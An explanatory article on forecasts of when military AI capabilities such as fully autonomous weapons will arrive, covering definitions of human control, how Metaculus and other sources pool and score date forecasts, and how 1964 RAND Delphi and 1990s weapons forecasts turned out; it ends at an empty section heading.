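# Forecasts of when military AI capabilities will arrive, and how to read their wide date ranges

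## How a forecast of a date is made, pooled and scored

Forecasts of military artificial intelligence are estimates of when armed forces will acquire or use particular AI systems, or of how likely they are to do so by a given year. Researchers collect them by surveying experts, and volunteers post them on forecasting websites. A forecast is usually presented as a single date with a range around it that often spans ten years. Its meaning depends on what event the forecasters had in mind, how they expressed their uncertainty, and what calculation was used to combine their answers.

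Metaculus is a website on which thousands of people forecast future events. A Metaculus question opened in May 2025 asks when a member of the G-20, a group of large economies, will put lethal AI weapons into service that are fully autonomous, with "no human-in-the-loop". In November 2025, the pooled forecast of seventeen people had a median of May 2031 and a range from 26 April 2029 to July 2037. The median is the date by which the forecast gives the event an even chance of having happened. The range covers the middle half of the forecast, leaving a one-in-four chance that the event comes before late April 2029 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after July 2037. An event in 2028 or 2041 would therefore not refute the forecast. The most likely date may be earlier than May 2031, because the part of the range after the median is three times as long as the part before it, which suggests an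 early peak and a long tail of later dates. The published dates alone don't show whether the seventeen people were each unsure across eight years, or whether some were confident of 2028 and others of the 2040s.

### Military AI and levels of human control

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses "AI" as a catch-all for computing techniques that solve problems that previously only human cognition could solve. Armed forces use such techniques in many places. Decision-support software analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who then acts. AI in command systems operates at a higher level, in the networks commanders use to receive warnings, plan operations and issue orders, including orders to nuclear forces. An autonomous weapon,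 once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Autonomy does not require AI, since an autonomous system can follow a predefined sequence of actions. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, gives the example of Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed to launch a nuclear attack. Forecasts about "AI in nuclear command" and "automated nuclear launch" can therefore concern different capabilities, and the second may already have arrived.

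Creutz also sets out the usual scale of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of lethal force. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous under the definition above, because it attacks without waiting for approval. The common phrase "no human in the loop" is therefore ambiguous, because some readers take it to mean only that nobody approves each attack, and others that nobody can stop one. The level of control may also depend on settings and orders, so the same drone can need approval one day and not the next, and outsiders can't tell from a photograph which setting it is using.

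Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon either. Bruun and colleagues report that at United Nations talks in Geneva in 2025, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. States on this side warned that if "identify" were dropped, the talks could cover guided missiles. States including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word would narrow the scope too far. The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades, because the first autonomous weapon entered service long ago if guided missiles count, but may not have arrived yet under a narrow definition.

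### Four kinds of event

Even with a fixed definition, "when will autonomous weapons arrive?" has at least four possible answers.

A weapon becomes technically possible when engineers could build it from existing parts and methods. That date may pass without any visible event, so it is a poor subject for a forecast that someone must later judge.

A demonstration shows, in public or in a report, that a system works, at least under chosen conditions. Creutz mentions two Chinese examples. China presented a robot dog carrying a machine gun in 2024, and its drone Jiutian, a mothership for swarms of smaller drones, made its first successful flight in December 2025. Neither event shows that a military unit can rely on the system or that the system would attack without approval.

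Fielding means putting a system into service with operational forces. It requires money, production, training and permission as well as working technology, so it can come many years after a demonstration or never happen.

For use in combat to count as acknowledged, someone who knows the facts must also admit them. According to Creutz, it remains unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed people on the battlefield. Writers usually cite an alleged attack in Libya in 2020 with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, and Israel's use of Lavender, an AI-assisted system for finding suspected members of Hamas. States and manufacturers have been unwilling to say whether either case qualifies. Use may therefore come before acknowledgement, by an unknown interval. It may also come before formal fielding, since a country at war can try out prototypes at the front.

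In forecasts of civilian AI, such distinctions can move a date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, separate technical capability from deployment and from change in society. In a survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the median date for machines that can outperform people at every task and the median date for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. They add that definitions account for only part of the disagreement among forecasters, since people with similar training looking at the same data still reach very different dates.

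Forecasting platforms use resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" when reports conflict or don't cover what happened. If the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't fit them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. Secrecy makes an ambiguous resolution a real risk for questions about weapons.

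### The date forecast as a curve

A date forecast is a probability distribution over when an event will happen, so it shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single year would not. Metaculus introduced date questions in *Me-calculus* (2016), which explains that each user has a fixed amount of probability to assign and can make the distribution narrow if fairly certain or wider if not. The user drags a slider to shape a bell curve over a span of dates. For beliefs with more than one peak, such as "either in the next war or not for twenty years", the user can add more bell curves and assign a weight to each.

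The same belief can be drawn as a cumulative curve, which is easier to use for decisions. The curve's height at any date t, written F(t), is the probability that the event happens by t. The curve starts near zero and never falls. A percentile is the date at which the curve reaches a given probability, so F reaches 10 per cent at P10, 50 per cent at P50 (the median) and 90 per cent at P90. The Metaculus forecast above gives four points on such a curve: 25 per cent in late April 2029, 50 per cent in May 2031, 75 per cent in July 2037 and 92.6 per cent at the start of January 2050.

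The remaining 7.4 per cent lies beyond 2050, the last date in the question's range, because the question has what Metaculus calls an open upper bound. This figure combines the probability that the event will happen after 2050 with the probability that it will never happen, and the two cannot be separated afterwards. With more than 5 per cent of the probability beyond 2050, the forecast has no P95. An average date cannot be calculated either, but the median can, as long as at least half the probability falls within the range. A closed upper bound would force forecasters to put all their probability before 2050, which would make every percentile earlier even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

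Forecasts of this kind come from four types of source, some easier to interpret than others. On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly, can revise them until the question closes, and earn scores. In a play-money market such as Manifold, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. The price for "by 2030" gives only one point on a cumulative probability curve, so a market needs several contracts with different dates to trace the curve. In a one-off survey, each respondent answers once, usually without any reward for accuracy. Many surveys collect only two or three points per person, and an analyst fits a curve through them. In a repeated panel, the same people answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The range of answers often narrows from round to round,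 which may reflect better arguments or only conformity.

### Two ways of pooling, and two very different ranges

Pooling means combining several people's forecasts into one. The two main rules for pooling dates can give very different results. For example, expert A might give a median of 2030 and a middle half from 2029 to 2031, and expert B a median of 2040 and a middle half from 2038 to 2042. Both forecasts are normal distributions (symmetrical bell curves), with standard deviations of about 1.5 years for A and 3 years for B.

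The first rule is to average the percentiles. The experts' 25th percentiles, 2029 and 2038, average to 2033.5 (mid-2033), and their 75th percentiles, 2031 and 2042, average to 2036.5. The pooled median is 2035.

The other rule is to average the probabilities date by date. At the start of 2030, A's cumulative curve is at 50 per cent and B's is at almost zero, so the pooled curve is at 25 per cent, which makes 2030 the pooled 25th percentile. By 2040, A's curve has reached practically 100 per cent and B's 50 per cent, so the pooled curve is at 75 per cent. The pooled curve crosses 50 per cent about a third of the way through 2033.

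| | P10 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2028.1 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2031.9 |
| Expert B | 2036.2 | 2038 | 2040 | 2042 | 2043.8 |
| Percentiles averaged | 2032.1 | 2033.5 | 2035 | 2036.5 | 2037.9 |
| Probabilities averaged | 2028.8 | 2030 | 2033.3 | 2040 | 2042.5 |

Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a forecast whose middle half spans ten years, while averaging their percentiles gives one whose middle half spans three. The mean date is 2035 under both rules. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the distance between the experts' central dates adds spread when one averages probabilities but not when one averages percentiles. If A and B had held identical curves, the two rules would have given identical results.

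Averaging percentiles gives a 50 per cent chance to the period from mid-2033 to mid-2036, although A gives that period less than 1 per cent and B about 10 per cent. Averaging probabilities keeps two peaks, one around 2030 and one around 2040, and puts the median between them in 2033, a year with only about a 1.5 per cent chance in the pooled forecast. A planner who took that median as the group's best guess would be preparing for one of the least likely years of the decade. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) varies the weights on a similar pair of normal curves. In that example, percentile averaging always produces a single peak, with tails generally thinner than those of both original curves.

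Statisticians disagree about whether to average forecasters' probabilities or their percentiles. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the first vertical averaging and the second horizontal averaging, after their directions on a graph of cumulative curves. If each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often events happen, vertical averaging gives a range that is too wide. If each forecaster's own range is too narrow, the range from horizontal averaging can be too narrow as well. They propose averaging at an angle between the two, and treat the choice of rule as an empirical question for each application.

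The case of A and B supports the wide range. A gives less than one chance in ten million that the event comes after 2038, and B gives about one in a thousand that it comes before 2031. At least one of them is far too sure, and averaging their percentiles would produce a confident forecast for a period that both consider unlikely. A narrower range is better supported when the experts' curves overlap heavily and their past ranges have proved reliable.

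### How Metaculus pools

For a yes/no question, Metaculus takes a median of the individual probabilities. In an example from its documentation, three people say 80, 60 and 20 per cent, and the community prediction is 60. It would still be 60 if the last person had said 1 per cent. For a date question, Metaculus averages the individual probability curves into one weighted curve, so an outlier affects the result. Someone who thinks the event will never happen, for example, adds to the probability beyond the last date. A wide range on a Metaculus date question can therefore come from individual doubt, from disagreement, or from both.

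Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight. In its published formula, the weight of forecast number n is proportional to e raised to the square root of n. With 17 standing forecasts, the newest carries about 15 per cent of the total weight, the oldest less than 1 per cent, and the newest four together about half. A few new forecasts can therefore move the pooled forecast on a small question a long way, even if the other forecasters have learned nothing new.

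By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a question that stays open for 25 years, a forecast can therefore stand unchanged for two and a half years, which is a long time in a field that changes from month to month.

Stale or clumsy forecasts can widen the pooled range on their own. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 Metaculus users made in 2022 about the spread of mpox, and gave each person's forecast equal weight when combining them. As the end date approached, the median of the combined forecast moved towards the true number, but its 80 per cent range did not narrow at the same pace. One week before the deadline for counting cases in Canada, the combined forecast still had a 10th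 percentile of 38, although Canada already had 260 cases and a cumulative count should not fall.

The team suspected that the entry tool had widened the forecasts. Several questions used a logarithmic scale, on which a curve that looks reasonable on the screen has a very long upper tail in ordinary numbers. The platform also did not let users assign zero probability to impossible outcomes. A long tail sometimes improved the scores, because the mpox outbreak grew faster than most people expected. Forecasting mpox counts over a few weeks is very different from forecasting weapons decades ahead, but the result does show that software can cause part of the width of a published range.

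### Calibration and scores

Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 50 events is well calibrated at that level if 35 of them happen, and overconfident if only 20 do. For date forecasts, the test is how often the event falls within the range that holds the middle half of the forecast's probability. Out of 40 events, about 20 should fall inside the range, 10 before it and 10 after it. If 35 fall inside, the ranges were too wide. The count has to include overdue events, because counting only events that have happened makes the predicted dates look too late.

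Calibration alone does not show how useful a forecaster is, so platforms also score individual forecasts. The oldest score in common use is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline. The Metaculus community prediction averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

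The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Many simpler rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the chance of rolling a six on a fair die, which is about 17 per cent. If the score were just the probability given to whatever happened, an honest forecaster would average 0.72, and one who exaggerated by saying 5 per cent would do better, averaging 0.80.

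Metaculus itself builds its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and zero is perfect for a yes/no question. A forecaster who moves from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains 0.009 when right and loses a further 2.3 when wrong. For a date, the score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date of the event. The two pooled forecasts for A and B, with height measured in probability per year, would score as follows:

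| Event happens at the start of | Probabilities averaged | Percentiles averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| 2035 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| 2040 | −2.7 | −4.2 |

The wide forecast scores better than the narrow one if either expert is right, but worse if the true date falls between their two dates. Metaculus rescales the time axis, which shifts all these scores by the same amount and does not change their order.

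The logarithmic score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the actual date, so it gives no credit for near misses. The continuous ranked probability score does account for distance, and Metaculus used it for date and number questions when it reviewed its record on AI. This score is the squared gap between the cumulative forecast and the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 after it, added up over time, and lower is again better. If a forecaster puts half the probability on 2030 and half on 2040, and the event happens in 2030, the gap is 0.5 for ten years, and the score is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years. A forecaster who had put everything on 2035 would score 5 years.

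This score gives a precise sense in which averaged probabilities are too wide. A forecast is realistic if, on average, its errors are as large as its spread implies. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that when every forecast in a group is realistic, the average of their probabilities is underconfident, by an amount that grows with their disagreement. Averaging percentiles gives better, but still not perfect, calibration in the same setting. The proof assumes that the individual forecasts are realistic, and for new weapons there is rarely a record from which to check this.

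A forecast can be perfectly calibrated but too wide to be of much use. If 50 of 100 weapons programmes reach service within five years, an analyst who gives every programme a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. So is an analyst who gives 90 per cent to half of them, of which 45 succeed, and 10 per cent to the other half, of which 5 succeed. The first analyst's Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.09, where lower is better, and only the second analyst's forecasts help a ministry decide which programmes to prepare for. A date forecast that spreads probability evenly over every year a question allows is like the first analyst's. Metaculus uses almost the same flat curve as the zero point of its Baseline score, setting aside 5 per cent for each open end, so a forecaster earns points only by placing more probability than the flat curve does on the outcome that occurs.

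A narrower range is better only if it is based on information, and checking this takes many resolved questions. A single event that falls inside a forecast's middle 50% interval is weak evidence, since an honest forecaster expects half of all events to fall outside such intervals. Sarma and colleagues found that there are still too few resolved forecasts about general-purpose AI to check calibration. Military questions that close in the 2040s and 2050s have the same problem, and many of them won't be scored for decades.

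## Weapons forecasts from 1964 and the 1990s, and how they turned out

Some weapons forecasts are old enough to check against events. In a study for RAND, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels of experts what the next fifty years would bring. One panel covered future weapon systems, and the others covered science, population, automation, space and the prevention of war. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of those who answered were RAND staff or consultants.

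### How the Delphi panels worked

The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires separately instead of debating in a room. Between rounds, they see a summary of the answers, which often includes dissenters' reasons. The method is meant to stop people from following a persuasive speaker or the majority, or from clinging to an opinion because they have already voiced it in public.

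Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. Members of the weapons panel first suggested 58 possible systems. They then rated how feasible and effective each would be, and estimated when it could be ready under existing policies and under a crash programme. Gordon and Helmer dropped 26 systems that most members considered infeasible or ineffective. In the last round, members gave a single date for each remaining system, allowing for how likely a crash programme was. Between 13 and 19 people answered in each round.

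The ranges in the study differ in meaning from those on Metaculus. Each member of the science panel spread probability over a series of time periods, and the researchers worked out the year in which that member's cumulative probability reached 50 per cent. They then reported the median and quartiles of these years. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the panel put the 50 per cent year before 1972 and a quarter put it after 1988. A quartile could also be "never".

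The 1964 ranges show only how far apart the experts' median dates were. If every expert had given 1975 as the median date for an event, the range would have had no width, even if each expert's uncertainty spanned fifty years. So there is no reason to expect half of all events to fall inside the ranges, even if every expert was perfectly calibrated.

The science, automation and space panels did provide some evidence of individual doubt, because members also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent sure an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year, so an event with an even chance of happening within 20 years would have a 90 per cent chance of happening within 36. If the yearly chance of an event that had not yet happened stayed constant, reaching 90 per cent would take 66 years, 3.3 times as long as reaching 50 per cent. The experts evidently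 expected the yearly chance to rise over time.

Feedback narrowed the ranges. On questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original, and the weapons panel's ranges shrank by about the same amount. Clearer questions may explain part of this. The science panel's median date for the popular use of drugs to control personality moved from 2050 to 1983 over two rounds of rewording and feedback. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they could only conjecture how much of the narrowing came from the wording. Panel membership also changed between rounds, and 36 per cent of the weapons panel took part in only one round.

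A narrower range was not always more accurate. The automation panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and in the third round the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that answering printed questions would count as understanding. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Computers that could read and answer such questions well appeared only in the 2020s, long after the final range but close to the end of the earlier one.

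Later experiments at RAND favoured Delphi over less formal ways of combining judgements. But Dalkey and Brown pointed out that most of them used almanac questions, whose answers the researchers could look up but the participants did not know. Only a few tested forecasts, usually short-term ones, so the experiments offer little evidence of how well Delphi forecasts weapons thirty years away.

### What happened to the 1964 forecasts

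Gordon and Helmer listed developments from the other panels that might matter for weapons, and suggested a military use for each. Fusion reactors might supply mobile power to armies, for example, and weather control might flood enemy territory. Six of these developments had the following dates and outcomes:

| Development | Median | Quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | A Soviet interceptor destroyed a target satellite in 1968 |
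| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage in 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by 2000, or in the quarter-century since |
| Substantial control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Global transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |
| Military force on the Moon | never | 1999–never | None |

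The two narrowest ranges contained the event, and the ranges of 13 and 20 years ended before it. The last two ranges have no upper end, so no outcome could fall after them. An upper quartile of "never" means at least a quarter of the panel doubted that the event would ever become more likely than not. Those ranges are wide because the experts disagreed about whether the event would happen, as well as when.

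The narrow ranges were also the ranges for the nearest events, so this doesn't necessarily mean that narrow ranges deserve more trust. Across the study, the width of a range was on average about equal to the number of years until the median. A median of 2000, 36 years away, would typically have quartiles of 1988 and 2024. It is therefore fairer to compare widths as a share of the distance from 1964 to the median. That share was 75 and 100 per cent for the two satellite forecasts, about 90 per cent for fusion, and only 50 per cent for weather control. Weather control thus had the narrowest range of the four, and its forecast still failed. Once distance is taken into account, narrowness is little guide to accuracy in this small sample.

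The 90 per cent dates allow a stricter test than the medians. In 1964 the science panel's median forecast put fusion 22 years away. The 90 per cent date was typically 1.8 times as far off as the median, which puts fusion's at about 2004. The panel's typical member was therefore probably about 90 per cent sure that fusion would arrive by then, and it did not.

The weapons panel's forecasts for 1984, as summarised by Gordon and Helmer, included small nuclear weapons for ground troops, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and effective ground-launched missiles against intercontinental missiles. The first of these already existed, since the US Army had fielded the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for infantry, in 1961. The other two forecasts failed. Lin (2026) recounts in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that the United States opened one missile-defence site, at Grand Forks,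 in 1975 and closed it within months because of the cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. By Lin's account, the United States still had no directed-energy weapon in full operational service in 2026, although the panel had also expected energy beams to provide an effective defence against intercontinental missiles by 2000.

The forecast closest to military AI was for an "automated tactical capability", which the panel also expected by 1984. The list of weapons defined this as battlefield computers, robot sentries and television surveillance. By 1984 armies had computers and television cameras but not robot sentries, so whether the forecast was right depends on which parts a grader considers essential. One respondent had complained that, with such descriptions, people who agreed completely about technology and politics could end up at opposite ends of a range because they had understood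 the question differently.

Secrecy made the weapons panel's task harder. Members with access to classified work could not use it freely, and those without access did not know about some projects already under way. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified study would have listed more weapons and given more reliable dates.

### The 1990s forecasts for 2020

A later set of forecasts seems to have done much better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a number of authors forecast what military technology would appear by 2020, including unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory compared these forecasts with events and rated their overall accuracy as "quite high" by several measures. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting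 of military technologies?*, gives the accuracy as 76 per cent or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

Kott explained the choice of period in an article for War on the Rocks. A major defence programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operational use, and the underlying science can take another ten years or more. Commercial technology forecasts usually look no more than ten years ahead, which is too short for decisions about military research.

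This long lead time also makes the forecasts easier. If weapons take twenty years to develop, many of those that entered service by 2020 were already projects in the late 1990s, and a well-informed author could read about them. A good test would compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as "everything now in advanced development will be in service by 2020". An accuracy of 76 per cent would be impressive if the rule scored 40 per cent, but not if it scored 75.

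In the preprint of the 2018 study, Kott and Perconti reported a large difference in accuracy, with strong statistical significance, between forecasts about acquiring and processing information and forecasts about other technologies. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to any particular weapon. An autonomous drone, for example, involves both kinds of technology, since it needs software that finds targets as well as an airframe, a battery and a warhead.

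Vague wording could inflate the figure. A forecast such as "Armies will make wide use of unmanned aircraft by 2020" can hardly fail, because it doesn't specify the range, the payload or the army. Kott and Perconti partly answer this objection by using several definitions of accuracy, the least favourable of which still gives 76 per cent. But a stricter definition cannot add detail that the original forecast left out, so a sufficiently vague forecast will count as accurate under almost any definition.

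Hindsight can make graders generous too, because someone who knows what happened can often find a reading of an old prediction that fits it. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) looks back at the 1964 study and concludes that many of its predictions came true, mentioning artificial organs and oral contraceptives, although the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. Graders may also have an interest in the result. Brookings' *A retrospective on the so-called revolution in military affairs, 2000-2020* examines two decades of military technology partly to validate the forecasting method in its author's next book. Kott and Perconti worked for a laboratory that plans long-term research, and they conclude that such forecasts can guide research planning.

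Generous grading is less likely to explain the gap that Kott and Perconti found between types of technology. A grader who was equally generous to every forecast would raise the accuracy of both groups, and would have to favour one group to create the gap. The gap is therefore probably better supported than the overall percentage, although the forecasts could also have been vaguer in one group than in the other.

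The available forecasts may not represent everything that analysts wrote at the time, and they may be better or worse than the rest. Kott described the supply of forecasts from the 1990s as lucky. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article about professional futurists, explains why many forecasts are never graded. Some belong to clients and remain confidential. Others become obsolete as conditions change, and by then the client has already acted or decided not to, so there is little incentive to go back to them.

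Forecasters in the 1990s also chose what to write about, so the percentage of their forecasts that were correct leaves out important developments that nobody predicted. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged the same limit in 1964, writing that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what experts could extrapolate from the present.

The last objection is that few long-range forecasts come with probabilities. Someone who writes that a weapon "will appear by 2020" may be nearly certain or may think it only somewhat more likely than not. If 76 per cent of such forecasts came true and the forecasters had been certain of all of them, their average Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50 per cent every time. If they had given each forecast a probability of 76 per cent, the score would be 0.18. The same record could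 therefore show poor or perfect calibration, depending on how confident the forecasters were. The 1964 study was better in this respect because three of its panels gave dates for both 50 and 90 per cent probability.

Forecasts on other subjects have these problems too. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation, began studying the record of long-range forecasts to inform its own long-term grants. For example, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, evaluated forecasts from a well-known 1967 book. A second analyst checked parts of the work, including whether it represented an earlier author correctly. Independent graders who do not know each other's marks would be a stronger safeguard, and the simplest remedy is to write precise resolution criteria before the event.

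### Lin on optimism about new weapons

Lin looks at individual weapons programmes and takes a much less favourable view of forecasts than Kott and Perconti. One of the clearest cases is the railgun, which uses electricity instead of an explosive charge to fire a projectile at more than five times the speed of sound. Its supporters hoped for ranges of over 200 nautical miles, and officials and contractors called it revolutionary. The US Navy spent about 500 million dollars over fifteen years and reached very high speeds in tests, but cancelled the programme in 2021. Heat wore out the barrels, the high demand for power slowed the rate of fire, and ships could not generate enough electricity. Other weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, were also progressing, and the Navy moved its money to them.

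Missile defence has a longer record. In 1961 the US Army's director of research testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, an early system of nuclear-armed interceptors. He thought it was the only system that could be working within a decade. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor. The short-lived site at Grand Forks followed nine years later. The Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s was supposed to shield the whole United States with interceptors, satellites and energy weapons. It cost tens of billions of dollars, and none of its defensive weapons entered service.

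Lin gives several reasons for this pattern. One is the planning fallacy, in which people judge a project by its best case and ignore how long similar projects took. The armed services also prize a "can-do" attitude, which makes it harder to say that something will not work. Programme managers have another reason to be optimistic, because their programmes compete for money and cannot prove their worth if they end early. Researchers call it "strategic misrepresentation" when people deliberately distort predictions to help win approval or funds. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a manager believes an optimistic date, and the effect on the budget may be the same either way.

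Lin cites Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His main example is satellite navigation. In 1977 government auditors criticised the proposal for GPS because the armed services had not formally established a need for it. In the Gulf War of 1991, portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Today nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft depends on GPS, and the armed forces worry about relying on it too much.

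Lin's evidence has its own selection problem. He chose technologies that people had called revolutionary, and most of his cases ended badly, so they cannot show how often weapons programmes fail. Many of the statements he quotes are also about a weapon's importance, not when it will arrive. If a contractor calls a weapon a "game-changer", for example, there is no date to check.

Lin discusses AI separately from railguns and lasers. He divides technologies into "artifactual" ones, which produce physical effects and face physical limits, and "architectural" ones, which organise existing equipment in a better way. The shipping container is architectural because a plain steel box changed how ships, cranes and lorries worked together. AI is mostly architectural too. Developers can change software without rebuilding a factory, so it can improve radically in much less time than artifactual technology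 can. Lin notes that most real weapons depend on both kinds.

Lin's evidence on AI is mixed. The US Air Force uses an AI system to predict part failures in more than 3,000 aircraft, and another system helps early-warning satellites detect missiles sooner. But an experimental program for recognising missiles was right only about 25 per cent of the time when the test images differed from its training images, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. In another test, marines got past a recognition system by hiding under cardboard boxes or turning somersaults. His sources for these failures date from 2020 to 2023, and AI changes quickly, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do.

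These forecasts are more useful as a warning about the step from demonstrating a weapon to putting it into service. Defence start-ups promise to improve their products within weeks, but a military buyer also has to certify the system, protect secrets and test it under operational conditions. Lin regards it as an open question whether start-ups can maintain their speed through these steps in large programmes. A forecast based only on the progress of AI models would leave these steps out.

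### Right direction, wrong date

Kott and Perconti's results and Lin's cases can both be correct because they measure different things. The forecasts from the 1990s had one distant deadline. If an army scheduled a new drone for 2005 but received it in 2018, the programme would be thirteen years late, but a forecast that such drones would appear by 2020 would still be right.

A general capability can also arrive by several routes, and any one programme is only one of them. If five independent projects each have a 30 per cent chance of producing a capability by 2020, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident of the capability and still expect any given project to fail. The railgun fits this pattern, since the Navy turned to hypersonic missiles as another way to strike quickly at long range. Missile defence has advanced too. Ukraine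 has shot down many Russian hypersonic missiles, according to Lin, but the shield over the whole United States that early supporters of missile defence promised was never built.

A single programme's schedule can look reasonable at every step and still be unlikely to hold, because many steps have to go well. If a weapon needs ten independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent. Independence is a simplification in both calculations, since one shared obstacle, such as a poor battery or a budget cut, could delay every project at once.

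Some of the uncertainty is about decisions that nobody has made yet. The 1964 weapons panel estimated that a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the systems. When members had to give a single date and judge for themselves whether a crash programme would happen, their ranges were typically about 1.4 times as wide as those for existing policies. That extra width came from doubt about what governments would do, so better knowledge of engineering would not have removed it.

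Forecasters may also forget that someone has to decide to build a weapon. For a few weapons, the panel's final date was later than even the date it had first given, assuming existing policies. Gordon and Helmer suspected that members had first assumed that the government had already decided to build the weapon, and only later considered when it would be ready for operations. A modern forecast of an autonomous weapon can be too early for the same reason, if the question is about when it will be fielded but forecasters estimate when engineers could build it.

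### Official targets compared with forecasts

An official target is a date a government wants to meet. Officials may choose it to win funding or to hurry contractors, and may know they will probably miss it. A forecast of the same event has to account for the chance of missing the target.

The 1964 space panel seems to have relied heavily on targets. Its ranges for events within the next 15 years were very narrow, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. The United States met its best-known target when it landed people on the Moon in 1969. But the panel also expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and none of these happened. The experts may have agreed closely because they all knew the same plan, in which case their agreement was no evidence that governments would keep paying for it.

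Officials sometimes defend a target in language that sounds like a forecast. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, argued that strategic missile defence was so desirable that the country would find solutions to any problems. Lin observes that this treats desirability as feasibility. Weinberger's argument gives a reason to fund missile defence, but no information about when it would work.

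An organisation that forecasts its own future may find it hard to separate its forecasts from its plans. *Harnessing the Genie*, a history of long-range forecasting in the US Air Force, describes large studies carried out about once a decade after the Second World War. Over time, the Air Force relied less on independent advice and more on its own staff. Staff know the plans and budgets better than outsiders do, but they also have more reason to assume the plans will succeed.

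Publishing a date can also change the outcome. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) focused less on particular predictions than on how forecasting shapes the future. A panel member in the 1964 study had already worried that a forecast would be circular if it affected the event it described. In reply, Gordon and Helmer defined f(x) as the probability of an event after someone publicly announces that its probability is x. A forecast of x is consistent if f(x) = x.

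For example, a weapon might have a 30 per cent chance of entering service by a certain year if nobody believes in it, and up to 40 percentage points more if an encouraging forecast attracts money. If the announced chance is x, the true chance is then f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. Announcing 30 per cent would raise the true chance to 42 per cent, and announcing 90 per cent would raise it to only 66 per cent. Only a forecast of 50 per cent would match the chance it produces.

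## Short-term questions on Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020 to 2026

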